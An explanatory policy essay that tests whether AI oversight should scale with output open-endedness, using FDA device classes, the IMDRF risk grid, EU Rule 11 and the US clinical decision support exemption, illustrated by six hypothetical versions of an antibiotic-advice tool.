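# Tiering AI oversight by how open-ended a system's outputs are: the precedent of medical device software

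## What oversight tiers are, and what makes an output open-ended

An oversight tier is a level of regulatory scrutiny with its own requirements for evidence, review and monitoring. Regulators who use tiers sort products into a few groups and require more from the makers of products in the higher ones. They do this mostly because agencies have a limited number of reviewers and proving safety takes makers time and money. Tiers help an agency keep dangerous products off the market without delaying many harmless ones by examining them all as closely as a heart valve.

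The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, assigns each medical device to Class I, II or III. The level of control typically matches the level of risk, according to the FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024). Makers of the lowest-risk devices follow general rules, such as registering the product and reporting faults, and can usually sell without prior review. High-risk devices need the agency's approval first. The European Union's governing law, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), has four classes (I, IIa, IIb and III). These depend on a device's purpose and inherent risks, according to *Intended purpose and classification*, a page from the Finnish regulator Fimea. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators founded in 2011, works to bring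 national device rules closer together.

Regulators can sort AI systems into oversight tiers by at least four criteria. The first is application domain, the field in which people use a system, so that software for hiring or credit faces stricter rules than software for choosing films. The second is the consequence of an error, which is the criterion device regulators mostly use. The third is the scale of the model, usually measured by the computing power used to train it. The fourth is the form of the output, which ranges from a yes/no alert to free conversation.

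A good rule tracks whatever makes oversight necessary, and officials can apply it without a long investigation. These two demands often conflict. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) observes that computing power and model size appeal to regulators because they are easy to define and measure, but argues that they are often poor proxies for harm. A rule based on output form also looks easy to apply, since anyone can tell a warning light from a chat window, but it is much less clear whether output form tracks the need for oversight.

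Under the proposal to sort AI systems by output form, oversight should rise with how open-ended a system's outputs are, whatever the domain. Part of the proposal's appeal is that open-ended systems may be hard to test. In August 2026 the FDA's device center published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that changes no policy. It covers generative AI, meaning models that produce new text, images or other content resembling their training data. Eglovitch (2026) reported in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* that, according to the center, the range of possible inputs and outputs for such devices may be too large for the usual testing on a representative sample. Perhaps reviewers should watch a product more closely if they cannot test it thoroughly.

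The claim that more open-ended outputs need more oversight could be false. Read literally, it means that a chatbot that talks freely about holidays needs more oversight than an alarm that gives intensive-care nurses a yes or no on sepsis. Anyone who finds that absurd rejects the strong form of the claim. A weaker form is that, of two tools with the same use and the same stakes, the one with the more open-ended output needs more oversight. The example doesn't refute this form, but it would also be false if something else, such as the harm a wrong output can do, explained every difference in scrutiny that open-endedness seemed to explain.

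Medicine is a fair place to test the weaker form, because its outputs range from alarms to conversation, but a single domain is a poor test of the words "whatever the domain". The record is also lopsided, since most of the more than 1,000 AI devices that the FDA's device center has authorized do not incorporate generative AI, according to MedTech Dive's coverage of the discussion paper.

### Defining and measuring open-endedness

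Output open-endedness is how many meaningfully different outputs a system can give in use, and how loosely that set of outputs is specified. Because it depends on the whole set, one answer is not enough to judge it. "Meaningfully different" means that two wordings of the same advice count as one output. "In use" refers to the finished product, so a powerful chat model has a narrow output if the product displays only "yes" or "no". A set is loosely specified when nobody can list its members, or write a rule that generates them, before the product is put into use.

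Consider a tool that helps a clinician treat a patient with a suspected infection, in a hospital that stocks 40 antibiotics. It could come in six versions:

- **A** gives a yes or no on whether the patient needs an antibiotic.
- **B** names one drug.
- **C** ranks the three most suitable drugs.
- **D** writes a treatment plan in free text.
- **E** holds an open conversation about the case.
- **F** chooses a drug and places the order itself.

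Information theory gives one way to measure the size of the output set. If a system can give N different outputs, picking out one of them takes at most log₂ N bits, where a bit is the information in the answer to one yes/no question. Version A has two outputs, so it carries 1 bit. For version D, suppose the model writes a plan of 200 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of a word) from a vocabulary of 100,000. With 100,000 choices for each token, there are 100,000²⁰⁰ possible strings, or a 1 followed by a thousand zeros. Picking out one of them takes at most 200 × log₂ 100,000, or about 3,300 bits.

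| Version | Output | Possible outputs | Upper bound in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| B | One of 40 drugs | 40 | 5.3 |
| C | Three of 40 drugs, in order | 59,280 | 15.9 |
| D | Plan of 200 tokens | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | about 3,300 |
| E | Ten replies of 200 tokens | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | about 33,000 |
| F | Order for one of 40 drugs | 40 | 5.3 |

Most of the jump between C and D is an artifact of counting every possible string, since nearly all of those strings are gibberish. Many of the meaningful ones are equivalent. For example, "500 mg three times a day" and "500 mg every eight hours" both lead a nurse to give the same dose at much the same times. But an error that adds one digit, turning 500 into 5,000, barely changes the string and could change the outcome for the patient.

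A better count would group together texts that would lead a clinician to treat the patient identically, and count the groups. This is easy for a tightly constrained version D. If the plan names one of 40 drugs, one of five doses, one of two routes and one of four durations, there are 1,600 possible regimens, which is under 11 bits. If the plan can also combine drugs, call for tests, set conditions for stopping or advise a referral, the number grows and nobody can give an upper limit. The count also depends on how finely the groups are divided. Clinicians would disagree about whether a five-day and a seven-day course are different advice, and it is hard to say whether "consider" and "start at once" belong in one group. There is no agreed measure of the number of clinically distinct outputs.

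Raw size can also be a misleading measure of open-endedness. Software that outlines an organ on a scan of 512 by 512 pixels marks each pixel as inside or outside, so its output can carry up to 262,144 bits, nearly eighty times the figure for the free-text plan. Hardly anyone would call it open-ended, because every possible output is an outline of the same organ and a reviewer knows in advance what a right answer looks like. The definition therefore needs "how loosely specified" as well as "how large", although there is no unit for measuring looseness.

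The regulators' shared vocabulary helps little with either. IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) lists many features that makers might describe, including output type. Output type has three categories: a clinical interpretation or intervention, a workflow recommendation (such as which scan to run), and data such as a measurement or a cleaned-up image. Diagnoses, recommended treatments and treatment plans all fall in the first, so versions A to D would probably share a category. The list has no feature for the number of possible outputs.

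A, B, C, D and E can still be ordered, since few people would dispute that they run from less to more open-ended. That ordering may be enough to decide which of two tools deserves closer scrutiny, but it does not show where one tier should end and the next begin.

### Properties often confused with output open-endedness

Discussions of generative AI often treat several properties as one, partly because the best-known chatbots have most of them. In 2024 the FDA paired two of them when it wrote of devices with "open-ended input and output formats", but a system can have one without the other. Version A could read a clinician's free-text notes and still answer only yes or no, while version D could take a fixed form of laboratory values and write a page of prose. *Open-ended inputs* cause their own problems, since no tester can try every possible note, but they don't add to the set of answers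 the designer allowed.

*Variation between runs* means that the same input can give different outputs. Gerke, Babic and colleagues (2020), in *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software*, reported that every AI device the FDA had reviewed up to then was "locked", meaning it returned the same result for the same input and did not change with use. A text generator can come close to that. Its designers can make it choose the likeliest token at every step, so that the same patient record yields the same plan every time, but the set of possible plans across all patients is still enormous. A badly built version A, by contrast, might answer yes on Monday and no on Tuesday for the same patient. That would be alarming, but each answer would still contain only 1 bit.

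The *generality of the model* is probably the easiest of these properties to mistake for open-endedness, because lawmakers have sometimes used one to define the other. Wang and colleagues note that some policy definitions call an AI general-purpose if it produces content and task-specific if it produces predictions. They prefer a definition based on training, in which a general-purpose model learns by filling in missing pieces of its training data, not by practicing a particular task, and remains general-purpose even after a developer tunes it to make predictions. So version A might run on the same model as version E. Similarly, the FDA's 2024 paper describes how one foundation model (a large general-purpose model on which other developers build products) could support both a tool that finds tumor tissue in a biopsy image and a chatbot that discusses the image. A rule about outputs would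 separate these two tools even though they share a model.

Version F is in the list because of *autonomy*, the degree to which software acts without a person's direction or intervention. The IMDRF inventory treats this as a feature separate from output type. Its scale runs from outputs that a user weighs in making a decision to outputs that affect care with no user involved. F has the same 40 possible outputs as B, but its choice takes effect without anyone stepping in. MedTech Dive reported that the 2026 discussion paper includes a similar example, a device that prescribes antibiotics for strep throat by itself. An older example is IDx-DR, which the FDA authorized in 2018 to give a very narrow output, a screening decision for an eye disease that affects people with diabetes. Its maker promoted it as the first autonomous AI system to win clearance for a diagnostic decision. Gerke and colleagues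 dispute that it is fully autonomous, since staff must take the images and physicians must respond to the result.

Directiveness, which is closely related to autonomy, is how strongly an output points its user to one particular action. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists the four levels of activity that the FDA's discussion paper uses to assess risk: non-directive, action directing, action taking under a clinician's supervision, and fully autonomous. Sorting outputs by directiveness would sometimes reverse their order by open-endedness. For example, Version B, which gives one drug and no alternatives, is more directive but less open-ended than a free-text plan that sets out considerations and leaves the choice open.

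AI researchers already use the phrase *open-ended AI* in a different sense. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, adopt a definition from Hughes and colleagues (2024), under which a system is open-ended if it keeps producing artifacts that are both novel and learnable to an observer. The artifacts are novel if, for an observer who stops learning at some point, there will always be later ones that are harder to predict than earlier ones. They are learnable if an observer who has seen more of the history predicts later ones better. Both conditions describe a process over time, such as a program that invents ever harder problems and solves them, whereas output open-endedness describes the range of outputs a product can produce at one time. A chatbot whose model never changes has a vast range, but it does not meet the researchers' definition because it draws its answers from the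 same distribution on its thousandth day as on its first. Sheth and colleagues add that fully open-ended systems in their sense are not yet widely deployed.

### Intended use

Under device law, a product's intended use determines whether software counts as a medical device and which rules apply. Intended use is the purpose that the maker declares or otherwise shows for the product. In the United States, the eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), a section of the online code of federal regulations, defines it as the objective intent of the people legally responsible for the labeling. Officials may infer that intent from what those people say, the product's design or the circumstances of its distribution. A firm's knowledge that clinicians use an authorized device for another purpose is not enough on its own to show that the firm intends that purpose. The European Union uses the term "intended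 purpose" and ties it to the manufacturer's own label, instructions, advertising and clinical evaluation.

Suppose a company sells version E as a study aid for medical students, but builds it to ask for a patient's kidney function and reply with a dose. In the United States, that design can count as evidence of a medical purpose, whatever the label says. A foundation model generally has no medical intended use, but it can be built into a medical device as well as many products that are not devices. The IMDRF treats two otherwise identical products with different intended contexts of use as distinct devices.

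The forum also offers makers a model statement of intended use, with blanks for the condition, the patients, the users, the inputs and a description of the outputs, and advises them to avoid language that is too general or open-ended. The maker of version A can describe the outputs in a few words, but it is hard to know what the maker of version E should write. The FDA has said that uncertainty about the limits of a device's output can also make it hard for regulators to confirm the bounds of its intended use, and that without a well-defined intended use the agency may struggle to assign the device to a class.

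## How regulators rank medical software by the harm a wrong output can do

Regulators judge how much harm a wrong output could do by looking at the product's intended use. The best-known ranking of software on this basis is a grid in the IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014). It covers software as a medical device (SaMD), meaning software that has a medical purpose of its own and is not part of a hardware device. An app that checks for irregular heartbeats is SaMD, but the program that runs an infusion pump is not. The grid has no legal force, and *Software as a Medical Device* states that the grid is not a regulatory classification. European authorities have still used it to interpret their own law, and the European Commission now wants to add some of the grid's terms to that law.

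### The IMDRF grid

One axis of the grid is the state of the patient's condition. In a *critical* situation, accurate or timely diagnosis or treatment is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious decline in health. In a *serious* situation, accuracy is important to avoid unnecessary procedures such as a biopsy, or timely treatment is important to prevent irreversible long-term harm. However, the disease is often curable, and there is normally some time to act. In a *non-serious* situation, the disease moves slowly and predictably and needs only minor treatment. Time matters partly because it gives a clinician a chance to notice a bad recommendation. A serious situation counts as critical if lay people use the software without a specialist's support.

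The other axis is what the output is for. An output is meant *to treat or diagnose* if it will lead to immediate or near-term action, such as delivering a therapy or detecting a disease. It *drives* care if it guides the next step by aiding a treatment or diagnosis, sorting patients by urgency or picking up early signs of disease. It *informs* care if it will not trigger action soon, such as when it lists options or gathers a patient's records in one place.

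| State of the condition | Treat or diagnose | Drive care | Inform care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Category IV has the highest impact on patients and Category I the lowest. If each axis is scored from 1 to 3, the category is the sum of the two scores minus 2, with a minimum of I. A tool that diagnoses a non-serious condition (3 + 1 − 2) therefore shares Category II with one that only informs care in a critical condition (1 + 3 − 2). This gives one step in the patient's condition the same weight as one step in the role of the output, which is convenient but not based on measurement.

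The IMDRF's worked examples are relevant to open-endedness because several have the same kind of output but fall in different categories. Software that predicts the risk of colorectal cancer in high-risk people is in Category III, software that predicts the risk of stroke or heart disease is in Category II, and software that predicts the risk of migraine in healthy people is in Category I. All three produce a risk score, perhaps on the same scale. Two other examples concern the same disease. Software that diagnoses whether a skin lesion is malignant is in Category IV, but software that supplies pictures and growth data to supplement what a clinician already knows about the lesion is in Category III.

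Other examples suggest that the cells are hard to apply. A calculator that gives diabetic patients their insulin dose is in Category II because it aids treatment, while an app that plays sounds to relieve tinnitus (ringing in the ears) is in Category III because it delivers the treatment. An insulin overdose can kill, so ranking the calculator lower is hard to defend. The provision on lay users might raise the calculator to Category III, but the drafters did not apply it there. They also put the stroke and heart disease score in the cell for informing care in a critical condition, but their justification fits the cell for driving care in a serious condition. This mismatch did not affect the score's category because both cells are in Category II.

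The drafters listed other features that affect patient safety, including the type of output, the transparency of the method and the user's ability to detect errors. But they based the category on only two factors, which they thought a maker could describe in a statement of intended use, and they specified that neither the transparency of the inputs nor the technology used changes it. The grid also leaves out the number of possible outputs, but this is weak evidence against using open-endedness, because there were no chatbots writing treatment plans in 2014.

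Risk managers usually define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but the grid mostly ranks severity. If open-ended outputs are more dangerous, it is probably because they are wrong more often or their errors are harder to spot, both of which raise the probability of harm. The grid shows that regulators can rank software without considering open-endedness, but it doesn't show that they should.

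### The six antibiotic tools

Suppose the maker's statement of intended use for each of the six versions of the antibiotic tool covers every hospital patient with a suspected infection. Some of those patients will have sepsis, which can kill within hours. Software intended for several situations takes the highest category that applies, so all six versions belong in the critical row.

Version B, which names one drug, counts as driving care because the IMDRF's definition includes support for the safe and effective use of medicines. That puts it in Category III. Version D, the free-text plan, is far more open-ended, but it is also in Category III because it helps the same clinician make the same decision about the same patient. Version A, which gives a yes or no, is in Category III too.

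Version F is no more open-ended than B, but it places the order itself, which leads directly to treatment and moves it up to Category IV. If the maker of version E, the open conversation, intended it only to summarize the record and explain the options in a guideline, it would inform care and fall to Category II. The most open-ended of the six tools would then rank below the yes/no alert. The condition being treated matters just as much. A free-text plan that aids the treatment of athlete's foot would probably be in Category I.

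Open-endedness could still raise a tool's category indirectly. A conversation can cover almost any condition, so the maker of version E may struggle to write an intended use that excludes critical cases, and a single critical use raises the category of the whole product. But this effect comes from the breadth of the intended use, and the maker of version A could claim equal breadth for a tool with two possible outputs.

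The IMDRF's 2025 document on characterizing medical device software supplements the 2014 grid and does not replace it. Some readers of the draft had thought it would, according to comments that the drug industry federation EFPIA sent in April 2024. The document also covers software inside hardware devices, and it suggests that makers describe how far a user can evaluate the software's logic, from a decision tree that anyone can follow to a "black box". It broadens the idea of harm to include a loss of effectiveness, so a biased tool can count as harmful even if no one can identify an injured patient. These features would capture more of the concerns about version E than the 2014 grid does. But the document is not a classification guide, and a regulator using it as one would have to decide how much weight to give each feature.

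### Classes and routes to market in the United States

The FDA's *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device* summarizes the IMDRF grid, but the agency does not assign its classes that way. It classifies types of device by their intended use and by the controls needed to make them reasonably safe and effective. Each class has a usual route to market:

- **Class I** devices need only general controls, and most are exempt from review before sale.
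- **Class II** devices also need special controls, such as particular performance tests or warnings on the label. Most go through a 510(k), a submission named after a section of the statute, in which the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, called a predicate.
- **Class III** devices, which include many that sustain life, generally need premarket approval. The maker has to show that the device itself is reasonably safe and effective, usually with clinical trials.

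A new type of device with no predicate automatically goes into Class III, even if it poses little danger. Through the De Novo route, its maker can ask the FDA to place it in Class I or II instead. If the agency agrees, later makers can use the device as a predicate. The eye-screening system IDx-DR entered Class II this way. Some decision support software has no class because US law does not count it as a device if a clinician can check its reasoning.

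The form of a device's output can affect its route to market, although it does not define any of these classes. For a 510(k), the new device must have the same intended use as its predicate, and any difference in technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. Suppose version B were on the market in Class II and the maker of version D cited it as a predicate. Even if the intended use were identical, a reviewer could reasonably decide that free text raises different questions, because it can contain an invented dose or contradict itself. The maker of D would then need the De Novo route or premarket approval. Two tools with the same use and the same stakes could therefore face different scrutiny because one is more open-ended.

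The FDA has recently moved further from the IMDRF's approach to software. On January 7, 2026, it withdrew *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD): Clinical Evaluation*, according to Fitzgerald (2026). This December 2017 guidance covered how makers could show that a SaMD output has a sound link to the condition, that the software computes it correctly and that it is useful for the intended patients. The IMDRF wrote the text, and Citeline's *Next Step In Global Convergence* described the draft as the FDA's first attempt to adopt one of the forum's documents wholesale. McCarty (2026), in *CDRH withdraws guidance for clinical evaluation of SaMD*, wrote that the withdrawal appeared to fit a wider relaxation of digital health rules. The withdrawal did not change the three device classes, which are based on statute, but American makers lost an official account of how the IMDRF's ideas apply to clinical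 evidence. The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026 suggests a different two-axis grid for generative AI.

### Rule 11 in the European Union

Rule 11 of the EU's medical device regulation classifies software. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in Class IIa by default. It moves up to Class IIb if such a decision could seriously worsen someone's health or lead to surgery, and to Class III if it could cause death or an irreversible decline in health. Software that monitors physiological processes is also in Class IIa, or in Class IIb if it tracks vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger. All other software is in Class I.

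The line between Class I and IIa matters most to makers because they can certify Class I software themselves. For higher classes, they need an independent assessor, called a notified body, before they can put the product on the market. Only 51 notified bodies had been designated under the regulation by December 2025, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). Makers of Class III devices usually must also run a clinical investigation.

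Read literally, Rule 11 would put all six antibiotic tools in Class III, because a wrong decision about antibiotics in sepsis could cause death. The EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, made up of national authorities' representatives, publishes less strict guidance that combines the rule with the IMDRF grid. It puts software that treats or diagnoses a critical condition in Class III. Software that drives care in a critical condition, or treats or diagnoses a serious one, is in Class IIb. The other six cells of the grid are in Class IIa.

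| Version | Role of the output | IMDRF category | Rule 11 class under the guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: yes or no | Drives care | III | IIb |
| B: one drug | Drives care | III | IIb |
| C: three drugs, ranked | Drives care, or arguably informs it | III or II | IIb or IIa |
| D: free-text plan | Drives care | III | IIb |
| E: open conversation | Drives or informs care, depending on its intended use | III or II | IIb or IIa |
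| F: places the order | Treats | IV | III |

These placements involve judgment, especially for C. A tired doctor may just order the drug at the top of the ranked list without weighing the other options, and then C works much like version B.

### The objection that Rule 11 ranks software too high

Critics object that Rule 11 puts nearly all medical software in higher risk classes. According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, virtually no medical device software ends up in Class I. Baker McKenzie (2025), another law firm, notes that the rule has moved even most apps that patients use to manage their own conditions into higher classes. This happens because the rule assigns a higher class to software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. Most medical software does this, so little is left for the category "all other software". The German consultancy Johner Institute warns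 that the rule could further undermine Europe's capacity for innovation.

Even someone who doesn't care about innovation has reason to take the objection seriously. The guidance puts IMDRF Categories I and II together in Class IIa, so software that stores old blood pressure readings for a doctor to review later could face the same kind of outside assessment as an insulin calculator.

Defenders of the rule can reply that the lower class may never have been the right one. An app that wrongly reassures someone with asthma can do real damage, and in Class I nobody outside the company would have to check it before sale. If most medical software influences treatment, perhaps most of it belongs above the lowest class. The Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME) made a related argument in its *Proposed amendments to the Commission’s Proposal for a targeted revision* (2026), which opposed looser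 evidence requirements for high-risk devices. It cited a cohort study in which high-risk devices approved through flexible European routes had a 2.9 times higher likelihood of safety alerts and recalls than similar devices in the United States. But that study predates the current regulation and concerns high-risk devices, so it is little help in deciding whether a symptom diary needs review by a notified body. The defenders' reply justifies outside checks on software whose errors could do serious harm, but not putting six of the nine cells in one class.

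The Commission has accepted at least part of the objection. On December 16, 2025, it proposed a new version of Rule 11 as part of a wider revision of device law. A Commission official said that the aim was to match classification better to clinical risk and to avoid up-classification, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. COCIR's *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026) reproduces the proposed wording. Class I becomes the default, and the exceptions borrow the IMDRF's terms:

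- **Class III** if the output is for a critical situation with a risk of death or irreversible deterioration.
- **Class IIb** if it is for a serious situation with a risk of serious deterioration or surgery, or drives care in a critical one.
- **Class IIa** if it is for a non-serious situation, drives care in a serious one, or informs care in a critical or serious one.

COCIR, a trade association for makers of medical imaging and health IT, argues that this may leave no software in Class I. Every situation is critical, serious or non-serious, and the exceptions mention all three. The exceptions also overlap, so Version B, used for sepsis, fits the descriptions of both Class III and Class IIb. When several descriptions fit, the highest class applies. But the law firm A&O Shearman expects that the change could put significantly more software in Class I.

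The wording supports both views. If "for a non-serious situation" covers every output, COCIR is right. If it covers only outputs that treat or diagnose, as the match with the IMDRF grid suggests, software that drives or informs care for a non-serious condition would drop to Class I. Even on this generous reading, only two of the nine cells would be classified differently than under the current guidance.

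COCIR would drop the distinction between driving and informing care, partly because makers can choose whichever word gets them the lower class. It would instead classify software by whether a health professional oversees the output. In a critical situation, software would be in Class III without such oversight and in IIa with it. Versions A to E would then all be in IIa if a clinician reviewed their advice, and F would be in III. This criterion measures autonomy, and again not how open-ended the output is. COCIR's members would benefit from lower classes. Their proposal also has a weakness similar to the one they criticize, since a maker can write "for use under professional oversight" on a product that busy clinicians will barely check. COCIR answers that authorities can examine whether the oversight is clinically meaningful. They can, but it would take the kind of investigation that a simple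 rule is supposed to avoid.

The proposal was not yet law in early December 2026. The European Parliament's public health committee had approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must agree on a final text before the proposal can take effect. Until then, makers have to classify their software under the existing Rule 11.

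## How US law exempts software whose reasoning a clinician can check

The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 exempted some medical software from device law by adding section 520(o) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Paragraph (1)(E) of that section covers clinical decision support (CDS), software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient's care. The FDA calls qualifying software "Non-Device CDS." Its makers can sell it without the agency's permission and do not have to follow even the general rules for Class I devices, so the exemption is in effect an oversight tier with no requirements.

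Unlike the IMDRF grid, the exemption mostly does not depend on how serious the patient's condition is. Both a ranked list of chemotherapy drugs and a reminder about an overdue vaccination can qualify.

### The four criteria

The exemption is a single long sentence in the official text on govinfo, the US government's publications site. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, divides it into four criteria. Software must meet all of them:

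1. **Input:** it does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that measures the body.
2. **Information:** it displays, analyzes or prints medical information, either about a patient or from sources such as clinical studies and guidelines.
3. **Recommendation:** it supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
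4. **Review:** it enables that professional to independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that the maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them.

The input criterion keeps much medical AI under device law, including anything that reads X-rays or heart traces, whatever form the output takes. Software that examines a scan and offers a ranked list of possible diagnoses is still a device. The FDA interprets a "pattern" as repeated measurements, so a single laboratory blood glucose result is ordinary medical information, while the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. Exempt software may use a cardiologist's written finding of an irregular heartbeat, but it may not analyze the trace itself. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between single and continuous samples, and in 2026 it added that routine vital signs taken at separate visits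 generally do not form a pattern.

The information criterion also covers the software's inputs. In 2022 the FDA limited these to information that clinicians normally discuss with each other or with patients. The 2026 guidance also allows information that clinicians rarely discuss, provided that well-understood and accepted sources support its relevance to the patient's care. A tool that predicts heart disease from weight, smoking and blood pressure would meet the criterion, but it would fail if it also used genetic variants with no established relevance.

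The recommendation criterion restricts the exemption to software for professionals. An app that calculates insulin doses for patients to give themselves is therefore a device. The FDA has also used this criterion to distinguish between forms of output.

### What a product should disclose

To meet the review criterion, the FDA recommends that a maker give clinicians several kinds of information:

- the product's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
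- the inputs it requires, how to obtain them, why they matter and how good the data must be
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated the algorithm, including the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies
- details about the particular patient that bear on the recommendation, including any missing or unexpected data.

Makers can take another approach if it also lets clinicians review the basis for the advice. In 2022 the FDA asked for a summary of the software's "logic or methods". In 2026 it changed this to a summary of the "general approach", which could include the logic. The change probably helps makers of machine-learning products, who can often describe how they trained a model but not how it reached a particular answer. In the 2026 text, the FDA also tells makers to put the most relevant details first to avoid information overload.

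Two of the FDA's examples are tools that rank treatments, but only one can be exempt. Both search a database of clinical studies using the patient's diagnosis and demographics, and neither is for urgent decisions. The tool that ranks chemotherapy drugs can be exempt because it gives the clinician the full study reports, summarizes the strength of each study and identifies the studies that best match the patient. The tool that ranks depression treatments is a device because it does not provide the full reports or identify the closest matches, not because of how many outputs it can produce.

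Another example, closer to modern machine learning, is software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The FDA treats it as a device because clinicians cannot tell exactly which inputs it uses, whether the developers kept the training and validation data separate, or which variables influenced the recommendation. Software that performs well on average still fails the criterion if the clinician cannot examine the basis for its advice.

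The criterion concerns what a maker intends and discloses, not whether clinicians actually check the software's reasoning. The guidance mentions that some developers may need to test this with users. But at the FDA's March 2026 town hall for industry, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, the agency's Aneesh Deoras said the FDA had no specific recommendations on what kind of usability testing would be enough.

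### One answer or a list of options

The statute does not specify whether a single answer counts as a recommendation. The FDA decided in its final guidance of September 2022 that it generally does not. In a webinar a few weeks later, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), FDA officials explained that software met the recommendation criterion if it gave a list of options, a prioritized list or a list of possible next steps. It failed if it gave one specific diagnosis, treatment or follow-up instruction, a treatment plan for a specific patient, or an urgent alarm. Risk scores for a specific disease also failed, according to Innolitics' *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022), which is a consultancy's transcript of the 2022 guidance despite its title.

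The FDA's reason was automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. A clinician given a list of options has to choose among them, but Jessica Paulsen, an FDA official, said in the webinar that people who see a single output are more likely to accept it as correct without considering other information.

Version C of the antibiotic tool, which ranks three drugs, is more open-ended than version B, which names one. The two have the same use and the same stakes, yet under the 2022 guidance B was a device and C could be exempt. B faced more oversight because it was more directive, whereas the proposal to sort AI by open-endedness would apply more oversight to C. But the guidance did not favor open-ended outputs in general, since version D, which writes a free-text plan, was also a device.

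A defender of the proposal could reply that B and C are both narrow, since a computer can list every possible ranking in C and a reviewer can check each of the 40 drugs. The proposal is mainly about free text and conversation, and comparing one drug with three is weak evidence about those. The comparison does show that a slightly more open-ended output can leave more of the decision to the clinician, and anyone ranking systems by output form would have to account for that.

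The FDA's guidance of January 6, 2026, reissued on January 29, still treats a specific output as failing the recommendation criterion. But it now adds a policy of enforcement discretion, under which the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements that legally apply to such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One example, very close to version B, is software that recommends a specific antibiotic for a clinician to consider, based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics. Other examples include a score for the risk of future heart problems and a treatment plan for cognitive impairment that a clinician should review, revise and finalize.

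It is unclear how strict the condition is. Several antibiotics are often suitable for the same infection, and software that picks one of them would seem to fall outside the policy. But the FDA's examples include software that recommends either conservative management or a referral to a surgeon for chronic back pain, a choice doctors can reasonably disagree about. At the town hall, Deoras said that the policy covers a single risk score "where providing a single risk score is clinically appropriate". It is much easier to show that giving one output is appropriate than to show that only one option is appropriate.

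### Time pressure and automation bias

In the 2022 guidance, urgency could disqualify software under both the recommendation criterion and the review criterion. The 2026 guidance removed urgency from the recommendation criterion, and the January 29 reissue deleted references to it that the first version had missed. Urgency still counts under the review criterion because a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to examine the basis for a recommendation.

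This explains why software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events gets enforcement discretion, while software that makes the same prediction for the next 24 hours remains a device, even though both give a single output. At the town hall, the FDA's Deoras explained that the 24-hour version fails the review criterion, and the new policy only helps software that meets every criterion except the one on recommendations. He added that other software warning of harm within 24 hours would not necessarily fail. However, an alarm for sepsis or stroke remains a device.

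The FDA also moved its discussion of automation bias to the review criterion and cut part of it. The 2022 text linked the bias to both urgency and single outputs. The 2026 text keeps the link to urgency and still lists the level of automation as something the agency considers, but it drops the passage about single outputs. The FDA still holds that a specific output fails the recommendation criterion, but it no longer gives its original reason. The remaining argument is that, under the statute's wording, software that gives a specific output directs the clinician and so does more than support or recommend.

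The change matters to anyone using this rule as a precedent. Researchers can test whether people check one answer less carefully than three, but not whether one answer is a "recommendation" within the meaning of the Act. A regulator in hiring or credit would have little reason to copy a distinction that depends on the wording of a medical statute.

### How the antibiotic tools would fare

If the antibiotic tool's intended use includes patients with sepsis, all six versions would probably fail the review criterion and count as devices, because those patients need treatment quickly. The form of the output matters only if the maker limits the tool to cases that can wait, such as a mild urinary infection in a stable patient.

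The table assumes this narrower use. It also assumes that the software takes in only symptoms, test results and past prescriptions, and that versions A to E explain the basis for their advice well enough.

| Version | Under the 2022 guidance | Under the 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A: yes or no | Device | Device, perhaps with enforcement discretion |
| B: one drug | Device | Device, with enforcement discretion if only one drug is appropriate |
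| C: three drugs, ranked | Exempt | Exempt |
| D: free-text plan | Device | Device, with enforcement discretion if only one plan is appropriate |
| E: open conversation | Depends on its intended use and answers | Depends on its intended use and answers |
| F: places the order | Device | Device |

Version A gives a specific treatment output, so it fails the recommendation criterion. The FDA might still exercise discretion, since it is often clear whether a patient needs an antibiotic. Version C is the most likely to be exempt, because one of the FDA's examples of exempt software is a similar tool that lists guideline-based options for adults with symptoms of pneumonia. Version F places the order before a clinician has reviewed anything, so it also fails the review criterion and cannot benefit from the new policy.

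Whether Version D is exempt depends on how the model writes. A page that contains an instruction to start a particular drug at a particular dose is a specific directive. A page that sets out three regimens, with reasons for and against each, is more like a list of options and could be exempt. The same model could produce both pages at the same length, so counting possible outputs would not distinguish them.

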